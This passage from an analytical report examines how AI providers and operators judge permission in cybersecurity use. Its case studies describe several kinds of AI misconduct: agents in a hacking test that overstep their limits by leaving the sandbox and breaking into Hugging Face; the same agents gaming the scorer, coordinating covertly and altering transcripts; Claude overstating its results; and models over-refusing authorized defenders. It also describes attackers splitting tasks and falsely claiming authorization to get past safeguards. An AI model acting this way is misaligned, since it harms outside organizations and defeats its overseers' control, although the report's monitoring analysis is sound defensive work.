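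The second is a *classifier*, a separate program that scores a conversation for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is producing it. Other software scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output. OpenAI reports that these safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity for its GPT-5.6 Sol model than for earlier models. That figure doesn't measure how much of the blocked activity was hostile. The company acknowledges that the safeguards hinder harmless users, who can retry their prompts on a less capable model.

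The third is review of the whole account, in which automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single exchange would reveal. An account's history can also change how the model answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model so it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The same request can then get different answers because the provider starts from a different base rate for each user.

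### An espionage campaign presented as security testing

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who claimed to be testers while using the company's model Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

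The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the overall attack, so no single copy had the full context.

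Anthropic found that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing programs and had written little malware of their own, so their tools would not have distinguished them from authorized testers. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack. A testing firm might reasonably organize an automated test in the same way.

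Claude also kept detailed records of the services, passwords and data it had found. Such records usually suggest a tester, who has to write a report for the client, but they are weaker evidence when a model produces them automatically, because an intruder then gets them without effort and has his own uses for them. Anthropic believes this group handed its access to other teams, which would have needed to know what had already been done.

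The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organizations where appropriate. The activity peaked at several operations per second, but that speed showed only that it was automated, since an authorized automated test could be as fast.

The case is good evidence that a monitor should look at combinations of tasks. Testers routinely scan networks and check passwords, but they seldom run a campaign against 30 major organizations in several countries. Anthropic does not report how many legitimate customers show similar patterns, or how many similar campaigns it missed, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the case. The company also notes that it can observe only the use of Claude. If attackers spread their tasks over several providers, each provider would see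 a smaller part of the pattern.

### Defenders whom the models refused

Providers also make the opposite mistake of refusing legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional red teams. All participants were authorized. The study examined replies from three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and counted refusals with a program that searched for phrases such as "I can't help".

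The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least often, at 6.6%. Refusals were most common for tasks that defenders urgently need to do during an attack, including securing a system's settings (43.8%) and analyzing malware (34.3%). The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

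The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts containing a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% for prompts without one. When the researchers had such prompts rewritten to remove the claim of authorization but keep the technical request, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

In one example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a "competition try-out" that would "train our cyber athletes". Llama refused, but agreed when the request instead mentioned a "challenge" that would "enhance our skills". The new wording contained almost as much information about permission as the old, so the change in Llama's response evidently did not depend on whether the student had permission. Some of these "defensive" requests, including this one, were for attack tools, and a reader who did not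 know about the competition might have refused too.

The effect is probably smaller than the reported percentages. When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the program found them in 50%. The program also counted "our network" and "pentest" as signs of authorization, though both are weak claims at best. The appendix describes rewriting prompts that a model had refused. If the researchers rewrote only those prompts, the refusal rate could not go up, and some of the drop may have come from models answering differently on a second try.

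Some of the groups were also very small. The most striking result is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined an attack word with a claim of authorization, but the other published rates imply only about ten such prompts.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of permission may alert a model that a request is sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. They regard the result as a failure to take authorization into account, but it could also be a correct use of weak evidence. Only about one in twenty of the students' prompts contained a claim of authorization. If one in four hostile prompts contained one, attackers would be five times as likely as students to make the claim in a given prompt. A model that could not verify the claim would then be right to become more suspicious, even though this would disadvantage the students.

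These models are now old, but complaints continued into 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had faced this problem in July, when its staff wanted a model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from an intrusion by AI agents. They first tried leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

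The log contained the attacker's own commands, so a classifier that recognized attacks by their content could be expected to flag the request. The request was legitimate because Hugging Face owned the machines and was cleaning up after the attack. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't name the providers or give the number of blocked requests, so the case can't show how common such refusals are. It advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own equipment before they need it, but does not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards.

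### Asking an attacking agent for its reasons

A monitor could also question the AI agent directly, as the decoy industrial control system described in *Stinging the Swarm* did. The results show that an innocent answer can be very weak evidence of innocence.

The experiment used 2,400 attacking agents, all running on the same freely available model, modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The researchers told every agent to raise each setting it could reach on a simulated water-pumping line to its maximum. They divided the agents into four groups of 600 and varied only the instructions about secrecy. The table lists the reasons the agents in each group gave when the system prompted them for one.

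| Instruction about secrecy | Reasons the agents gave |
|---|---|
| None | Openly destructive |
| Never reveal the instructions or the objective | Routine maintenance |
| Beware, because the network contains decoys | Openly destructive |
| If questioned, pose as a maintenance technician | Routine maintenance |

Only the last group had been given a cover story. The second group's agents had been told only to keep quiet, but they made up the same kind of excuse themselves.

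The agents' attacks varied much less than their explanations. Every agent read from the controller before trying to change anything, and about nine in ten write commands in the experiment carried the same maximum value. But the groups differed in persistence. Among agents with the secrecy rule, 55% kept attacking long enough for the system to divert them to a decoy, compared with 8% of those with the cover story.

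An openly destructive answer is therefore strong evidence of hostility, but a harmless explanation is very weak evidence of permission, because a hostile agent can claim to be doing routine maintenance just as an honest maintenance agent would. If every honest agent and half of the hostile ones gave this answer, it would lower the probability of hostility only from 5% to about 2.6%. Once attackers learned to add one sentence about secrecy to their agents' instructions, the answer might not lower that probability at all.

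The experiment only partly supports this conclusion because it included no honest agents. *Stinging the Swarm* quotes the agents' reasons but doesn't count them, and other models might answer differently.

A question is more useful to a monitor if the monitor can check the answer. Some of the agents invented work orders to support their stories. If a plant keeps a list of its work orders, the monitor could ask for the number, look it up, and check whether the order covered this controller at this time. The monitor would use the agent's answer only to find the record of what was authorized.

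An agent can also give a false justification without being told to hide anything. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's operators told it that it was helping a security firm with a defensive test. Claude might have repeated this if a target had been able to question it. The answer would have matched its instructions but been false about whether the work was authorized. An agent's account of its own actions can be wrong too. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results during the campaign and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

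### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Because a user can easily fake a claim of authorization, OpenAI has tried to establish who the user is. In February 2026, it launched a pilot program called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. The program loosened restrictions on defensive work for security professionals whom OpenAI considered trustworthy. It still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and unauthorized testing.

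By May, the program had three levels, and OpenAI published examples of how each one handled the same prompt. A user asked for a program demonstrating a known flaw in widely used web software. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for approved users wrote the program. The user then asked to run it against a live website. The version for approved users refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, built the attack and tried it on a local test server. The published exchange contains no question about who owned the website.

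In August, OpenAI reorganized the program under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for advanced testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue access removed the outer layer of software that screened cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself still refused some tasks, such as testing live systems. Red users got a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

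OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the outer screening made almost no difference for these requests, and Sol's own training accounted for nearly all the refusals.

The current arrangement depends on the model as well as the tier. OpenAI's help page lists more than a dozen models, and the table shows three of them.

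| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organizations | Organizations |
| Typical work | Reviewing and fixing code | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents | Authorized attacks and vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
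| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | With separate approval |

An individual who wants Blue access has to pass an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, it includes a government ID, the kind of customer screening that banks do, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. The applicant also needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that must be present at login, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in.

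Organizations go through business verification, then OpenAI's own review. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, companies with Red access must require their staff to use a central company login. Software must normally connect to GPT-6 Cyber from network addresses approved in advance. The reduced refusals are off until an administrator turns them on for particular people or projects.

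These checks can fail. OpenAI's troubleshooting page reports that after a technical fault in the verification process, the company withdrew Blue access from the people affected and asked them to reapply. The page doesn't explain the fault.

Approved users are still monitored. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November, it told reporters that the model would check in with the company more often when someone requested high-risk actions (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Shortly before the announcement, it had told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Users objected because their work might help train a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead then said that they could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data to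 prevent abuse.

Anthropic took a narrower approach with its Mythos Preview model, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organizations were getting access, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. A provider can get to know 40 organizations far better than thousands of individuals, but such a small group leaves out many legitimate testers. Choosing who may use a model, as both companies did, does not by itself determine which systems those users may attack.

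### What a verified identity proves

A successful identity check shows that a particular person or company is responsible for an account, and the security key makes it likely that the same person is still using it. A criminal who has to show a passport risks arrest, and a provider that bans him can recognize him if he reapplies under his own name. Approved accounts should therefore have a smaller share of hostile users than anonymous ones.

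A lower base rate of hostility can justify a different answer to the same prompt. If refusing an honest request does 1 unit of harm and helping an attacker does 50, as in the earlier example, the provider should refuse when the probability of hostility is above about 2%. It should therefore refuse all ordinary users who ask for a certain exploit if 5% of them are hostile, but help approved users who ask for it if only 0.5% of them are, even though it knows nothing more about the exploit or the target.

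Some attackers will still get help. Among 10,000 such requests from approved users, 50 would be hostile. At the completion rates in OpenAI's test, and if the model treated honest and hostile requests alike, GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards would help with about one of the 50, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with about 47. GPT-5.6-Cyber would also complete about 9,450 honest requests, compared with about 150 for Sol. Under the harms assumed here, that tradeoff is worthwhile unless helping an attacker does more than 199 times as much harm as refusing a defender. That is quite possible for an exploit that works against thousands of companies.

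Verifying a tester's identity does not establish permission to test a particular target, because that permission comes from the target's owner, who takes no part in the check. The two testers in the Iowa courthouse could prove who they were and who had hired them, but that did not settle whether the state had the authority to let them in. The tester whose script ran past midnight on Friday would have passed an identity check both before and after her contract expired. An employee of a respectable security company can also use his approved account to attack a former employer.

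OpenAI makes the same distinction in its rules. Daybreak users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and according to the help page, approval does not authorize activity on any others. The company's policy prohibits using its services to compromise systems "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Users accept legal responsibility for complying, which gives OpenAI grounds to ban or sue someone who lied but does not help a monitor identify who is lying.

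The rules are less clear about firms that test other companies' systems. The help page allows work on a system that someone else owns if the user has explicit authorization. But the onboarding guide grants access only for internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", and the help page directs companies with externally facing work to a separate partner program. A hired penetration tester would need to confirm with OpenAI that client work is allowed before using the model for it.

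A provider could check permission more reliably by involving the target's owner. It might ask a website's owner to publish a code on the site, which is how many internet services already confirm that a customer controls a domain. The owner could then sign a scope record listing the permitted systems, actions and dates, and the provider could compare each tool call with it. This would stop an attacker who only claims to be a tester, as the operators did in the 2025 campaign, unless the attacker could get the code onto the target's website.

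An intruder who has taken over a web server could publish the code himself, so the check works better before a break-in than during one. It would also be of little use for internal machines, whose addresses don't identify their owner, or for one company's systems running on another's equipment.

OpenAI advises its customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized, and offers permission settings that enforce those limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Since the user writes the scope, an attacker can list a victim's servers in it. When the user describes the permission truthfully, the limits guard against the model itself going beyond them.

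## AI agents that exceed the permission they were given

An AI agent can exceed the limits of its task even when its user has stated them truthfully. The company that operates the agent is better placed to notice this than a security operations center (SOC) watching an unknown actor, because the company knows which task it assigned and can link every tool call to a particular agent run. The operator can often also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out as they work. It can write the scope record before the agent starts, have software compare each action with it, and hold back doubtful actions until somebody approves them. A SOC often learns about permission only afterward, from a ticket or a phone call.

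These advantages help only if the operator uses them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had authorized to attack practice targets went on to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realize it for about a week.

### From practice targets to a real company

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It put the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

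Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They discovered that a shared service for installing software also let them leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the improvised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

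Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for getting the flag that way. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. They got in by using login credentials that users had exposed online and by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets there and downloaded four private code repositories.

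The San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI could authorize attacks on its own practice targets, but even an explicit instruction from OpenAI would not have authorized the attack on Hugging Face, because only Hugging Face could permit attacks on its systems.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its side

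Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when its alert-sorting software, which uses language models, connected several signals. In its July 16 disclosure, the company described the intruder as an autonomous system of agents that appeared to be built on a "security-research harness", meaning software for running agents on security research. It did not know which model the agents used.

This description was close to the truth, but it didn't establish whether the actor was a criminal, a careless researcher or a tester who had the wrong address. Intruders use testing software too. A summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for heads of security, lists signs of an AI-driven attack, such as many actions in parallel, repeated actions and invented material in the logs. An authorized test by AI agents could show the same signs, so they help identify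 the kind of actor but give little evidence of whether it had permission.

The two companies eventually linked the break-in to OpenAI through credentials. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found while investigating a separate alert. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's software service and an outside account where the agents had stored files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned that it was responsible through its request to revoke the credentials.

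According to the training organization SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not distinguish the scattered pieces of test code the agents left behind from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Rebuilding was a sensible precaution even if much of the code was harmless. SANS also reports that each of the agents' early probes, taken alone, was too minor for analysts to have investigated. Rob T. Lee, who wrote the SANS article, recommends the advice in the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem and discloses that he helped write it.

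### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack and one in the days after. The table is based on OpenAI's August report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents continued to communicate this way in June |
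| June 27 | A security tool detected a sweep of ports on the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The shared software service failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and fixed the flaw; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
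| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff investigated, stopped the test and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

The June 27 alert is the most instructive. The tool correctly detected a network sweep, and the responders were right that it came from a sanctioned test. But permission to exploit a practice target did not include permission to explore the network around it. OpenAI doesn't explain the responders' reasons, but it reports that incident response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages when they dealt with the July outage.

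These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. How informative a port sweep was depends on how often other tests had led to one without causing harm, which OpenAI does not report.

OpenAI also had a program for monitoring agents' written reasoning, but it had focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the monitoring would work on an incident OpenAI had not already studied, or how many other pages the team would have received that week.

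OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and testing. Responders who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This low threshold makes sense where a pause loses some computing time and a missed attack could harm another company. But the port sweep in June was real, and responders could let the same thing happen again within the 30 minutes if they count any activity from an approved test as a false positive.

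### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta is seeking court orders, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

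Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The warnings in May, June and early July give that argument some support, though they pointed more directly to trouble inside OpenAI's network than to an attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A court has yet to decide between these positions.

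The state's approach concerns what the company knew, did and told the public, so it largely avoids the question of whether an agent can have a guilty mind. That question would be harder to avoid under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes *intentional* access without authorization. The security writer Bruce Schneier has asked why prosecutors haven't used the Act. His *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) compares the incident with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control across the early internet. But Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI tried to keep its agents in a sandbox. A prosecutor would therefore have to find a person who meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

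### Danger, scope and goal

A monitor that reads an agent's trace can check whether an action is dangerous, whether it is outside the scope, and whether the agent is pursuing a goal other than the one it was assigned. These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is yes for the attack on Hugging Face, though not for other actions by OpenAI's agents.

| Action | Dangerous? | Outside the scope? | Another goal? |
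|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a practice target through the named flaw | Yes | No | No |
| Leaving a note to ask other agents for a missing file | Not by itself | Yes, since OpenAI meant to isolate the agents | No, the agent needs the file for its task |
| Calculating the flag instead of exploiting the flaw | No | Yes | Yes, to pass the test without the skill it measures |
| Breaking into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

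To judge *danger*, a monitor needs to know the command, the system it affects and roughly what damage it could do. Ordinary security products already help with this. The security company Elastic matched the stages of the attack with rules that its customers can switch on, and reports that existing rules watch for these types of behavior. These kinds of rules could also go off during the authorized part of a hacking test, because the commands used to exploit a practice target and a real one can be similar.

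A monitor can judge *scope* from the tool call and the scope record, without information about the agent's intent. Software could have compared each destination with a list containing only the assigned target, and flagged Hugging Face because it wasn't on the list. But the agents reached the internet through the shared software service, which they were allowed to use. Checking only their direct connections would therefore not have been enough, and the monitor would have had to trace each request to its final destination.

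The agent's *goal* is the hardest to judge. A single command rarely reveals it, and the scope record covers only what the agent is supposed to do. Useful evidence includes what the agent does with the results, how it reacts when the task is impossible, and what it writes about its plans.

### What the agents wrote about permission

Wijk and colleagues looked more closely at 10 to 30 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had that included the agents' reasoning. They found strong evidence that agents often knew they were doing something unintended, and no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

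The agents' reasoning is the kind of evidence a court would want under a law like Britain's Computer Misuse Act, where an offense depends on whether the person knew the access was unauthorized. Neither OpenAI's network logs nor Hugging Face's could have supplied it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, partly from agent logs it had recovered, and concluded that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions. It was right that the agents were trying to cheat, but their reasoning showed that more of them were mainly trying to learn about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, Wijk and colleagues classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for around 30.

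Still, an agent's written reasoning is evidence of its intent, not proof, because the text may leave out something that affected its choice or give a reason that did not. An agent may also recognize a limit without crossing it. One agent saw that another was uploading malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. A second proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after a third objected that this would be social engineering. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an agent wrote "out of scope" would flag these cautious decisions along with the attacks, so it has to compare what the agent wrote with what it did next.

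More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack joined in. Only three to six transcripts showed an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did so. Some saw no way to report what they had found, and at least one decided that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. An operator therefore can't count on agents to report each other, though it would take little effort to try giving them an easy way to do so.

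Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts had been altered in places, although OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The volume of transcripts was a bigger obstacle for the investigators, who had six days on site and relied on AI agents for most of the reading. Those agents made errors that took time to catch, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying but are not confident that they would have. They also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail, so the figures of 60 and 30 are approximate.

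### One search under three scope records

The right response to the same trace can depend on the scope record. Suppose a coding agent on a developer's laptop produces these four lines.

```
1  searches the project folder for "password", "secret" and "key"
2  opens the code that checks users' passwords
3  runs the same search in the developer's home folder
4  opens a file of cloud access keys
```

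The home folder holds the developer's files, and the keys in line 4 give access to the company's rented servers. The agent might be working under any of three scope records. The last one mentions a *staging server*, a copy of a website where developers test changes before customers see them.

| Task | What the scope record permits | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a login bug | Reading and changing files in the project folder, and running the project's tests | Allow lines 1 and 2, block line 3, and let the agent continue or ask for more access |
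| Audit stored secrets | Searching every file on the laptop and reporting where secrets are, without using or sending them | Allow all four lines, but stop the agent if it tries a key or sends one anywhere |
| Test the staging server | Reading the project folder and attacking the staging server with a supplied test account | Allow lines 1 and 2, block line 3, pause the agent and call the person in charge of the test |

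A simple rule that searches for the word "password" would flag line 1, but that line is a natural way to begin fixing a login bug. Line 3 is outside the scope of that task, but it isn't good evidence of a bad goal, since the agent may think an expired key is causing the error. Blocking the search does little harm. If the agent explains that it needs one particular file, the developer can look at it and add it to the record.

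The same line warrants a stronger response when it comes from the testing agent. That agent has attack tools and permission to use them, and a key from the home folder might give it access to the live website. Because a missed violation could do much more harm here, it is worth interrupting the agent at a lower probability that something is wrong. A monitor is also most likely to excuse the search in this task, because looking for credentials is normal in a penetration test. A reviewer who remembers only that the agent is running a test may allow the search, as OpenAI's responders did with the port sweep.

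If the monitor reads the trace only after line 4, it is too late to block the agent. Under the bug-fixing and testing records, the company should then replace the keys because the agent has already read them. Under the audit record, it needn't replace them for that reason, but it may still do so because somebody left them in an unprotected file.

The agent's reasoning can help the developer decide what to do after a block. "The test fails because a key has expired, so I'll look for a newer one" suggests that the agent is still trying to fix the bug. "I can't fix this, but another account may let me change the test result" suggests that it is trying to pass the test by other means, and the developer should stop it and check its earlier changes. The monitor should block line 3 whatever reasoning the agent gives, even if it gives none.

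### False alarms from monitoring agents

How often such monitors would interrupt honest work is harder to establish than how many of the known attacks they would catch. After the incident, OpenAI ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier tool calls, on records from the attack. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Measuring the false alarm rate would require running the same reviewer on agents that were fixing bugs or maintaining servers within their instructions, and OpenAI's report doesn't give one.

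Endpoint security tools have a related problem, because rules written to catch intruders flag programs that read stored credentials, open command shells or download and run code, and coding agents do some of these things for ordinary reasons. For example, an alert about an agent auditing secrets would be triggered by harmless activity. Elastic's mapping therefore shows that a company could detect the stages of such an attack, but not how many alerts it would get from its own developers' agents.

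Base rates matter as much for AI agents as for human intruders. If three of an operator's 30,000 agents leave their scope, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 300 false alarms to catch those three.

The agents in July were working together, so investigating one correct alarm about the message board could have led OpenAI's responders to most of the others. When agents work separately, each alarm needs its own investigation.

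An operator can reduce false alarms by matching the response to the evidence. Software can block a connection to an unlisted server and tell the agent why, which takes no human time. It can alert a person only when an action is both dangerous and out of scope. An honest agent whose scope record was too narrow will still trigger false alarms, but it loses a few minutes instead of its whole run.

Clear limits may also reduce violations. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the instructions and software it gives its coding customers, which encourage models to stay within bounds. OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the instructions alone helped.

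### When the instructions are vague

Many instructions describe a result without saying how to achieve it. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to edit a post on a practice social media site so that its "updated" time would show a particular value. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, obtained full control of the machine and changed the time that way. This satisfied the literal instruction, and the training process rewarded it.

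A person given the same job would probably have reported that the site didn't allow it. But OpenAI points out that users sometimes want a capable agent to find unexpected shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. The scope record could make the distinction clearer by listing the systems the agent may change, and could also specify what the agent should do if it can't finish within those limits. Without the second instruction, an impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to keep testing the limits. In the ExploitGym runs, the unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

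The ExploitGym instructions were less vague than the instruction about the post. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail the test. Many agents treated the warning as an obstacle to passing and looked for a way around it. Such a scoring rule doesn't necessarily tell an agent what it must leave alone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt, so outsiders can't check whether it also mentioned other companies' systems. Knowing this would help show how clearly OpenAI had set the limits, but it wouldn't change whether the attack was authorized.

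### Permission passed from one agent to another

Agents often receive instructions from other agents, which makes it harder to tell who has permitted what. On the message board, a few agents acted as coordinators and handed out assignments, and the recipients passed on parts of them. When Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Among the 100 agents whose motives they classified, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor as a reason for joining the attack.

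Some agents treated the board as if it could grant permission. One found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was allowed to check what they gave access to, because nobody on the board had prohibited it. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. But no agent on the board had permission to attack Hugging Face, so none could pass it on, no matter how many agreed.

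After some agents impersonated others, the agents invented a way to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them published keys for checking their signatures, and one agent reported that it had acted on a "SIGNED" authorization, apparently without verifying the signature. Verifying it would have shown which agent sent the message, but not whether that agent was entitled to authorize anything. Similarly, an identity check on a human user doesn't prove that the user is allowed to test a particular server.

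When one agent delegates a task to another, a monitor can attach the original scope record to the task. Each agent may narrow the scope but not widen it. If an agent with permission to read only the project folder asks a helper to search the home folder, the monitor can block the helper without working out whether the helper trusted the request.

A monitor that judges agents by their behavior has to know which agent is acting. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for its software service, and at first they used it to build a message board, without exploiting a flaw. The login gave them more access than OpenAI had intended and made it harder to tell which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends treating every agent as an insider with its own identity, special privileges and fixed limits.

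### When the scope record is wrong

An agent's scope record can go out of date just as a human tester's can, but an agent may act on the mistake much faster. Suppose the record for the staging test lists a server by its network address. An engineer then moves the live website to that address and forgets to update the record, so the agent attacks the live website. Software that compares the destination with the record finds a match and raises no alarm, and the agent's reasoning shows only that it is trying to do its job.

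A separate check for danger could still catch the error. The agent might find thousands of recent customer orders on a server supposed to contain invented data, or the monitor might notice that the server is handling real payments. Either is a good reason to pause and ask the owner, even though every action so far matches the record.

A record of permission can also be wrong because the person who wrote it had no authority to grant that permission. A developer may list a server that belongs to another department or to a supplier, and the agent's operator may have no way to tell. The operator can require the owner's approval for every system the agent is allowed to attack, and have that approval expire when the test ends. For an agent that only fixes bugs in one folder, this procedure would probably take more time than it saved.
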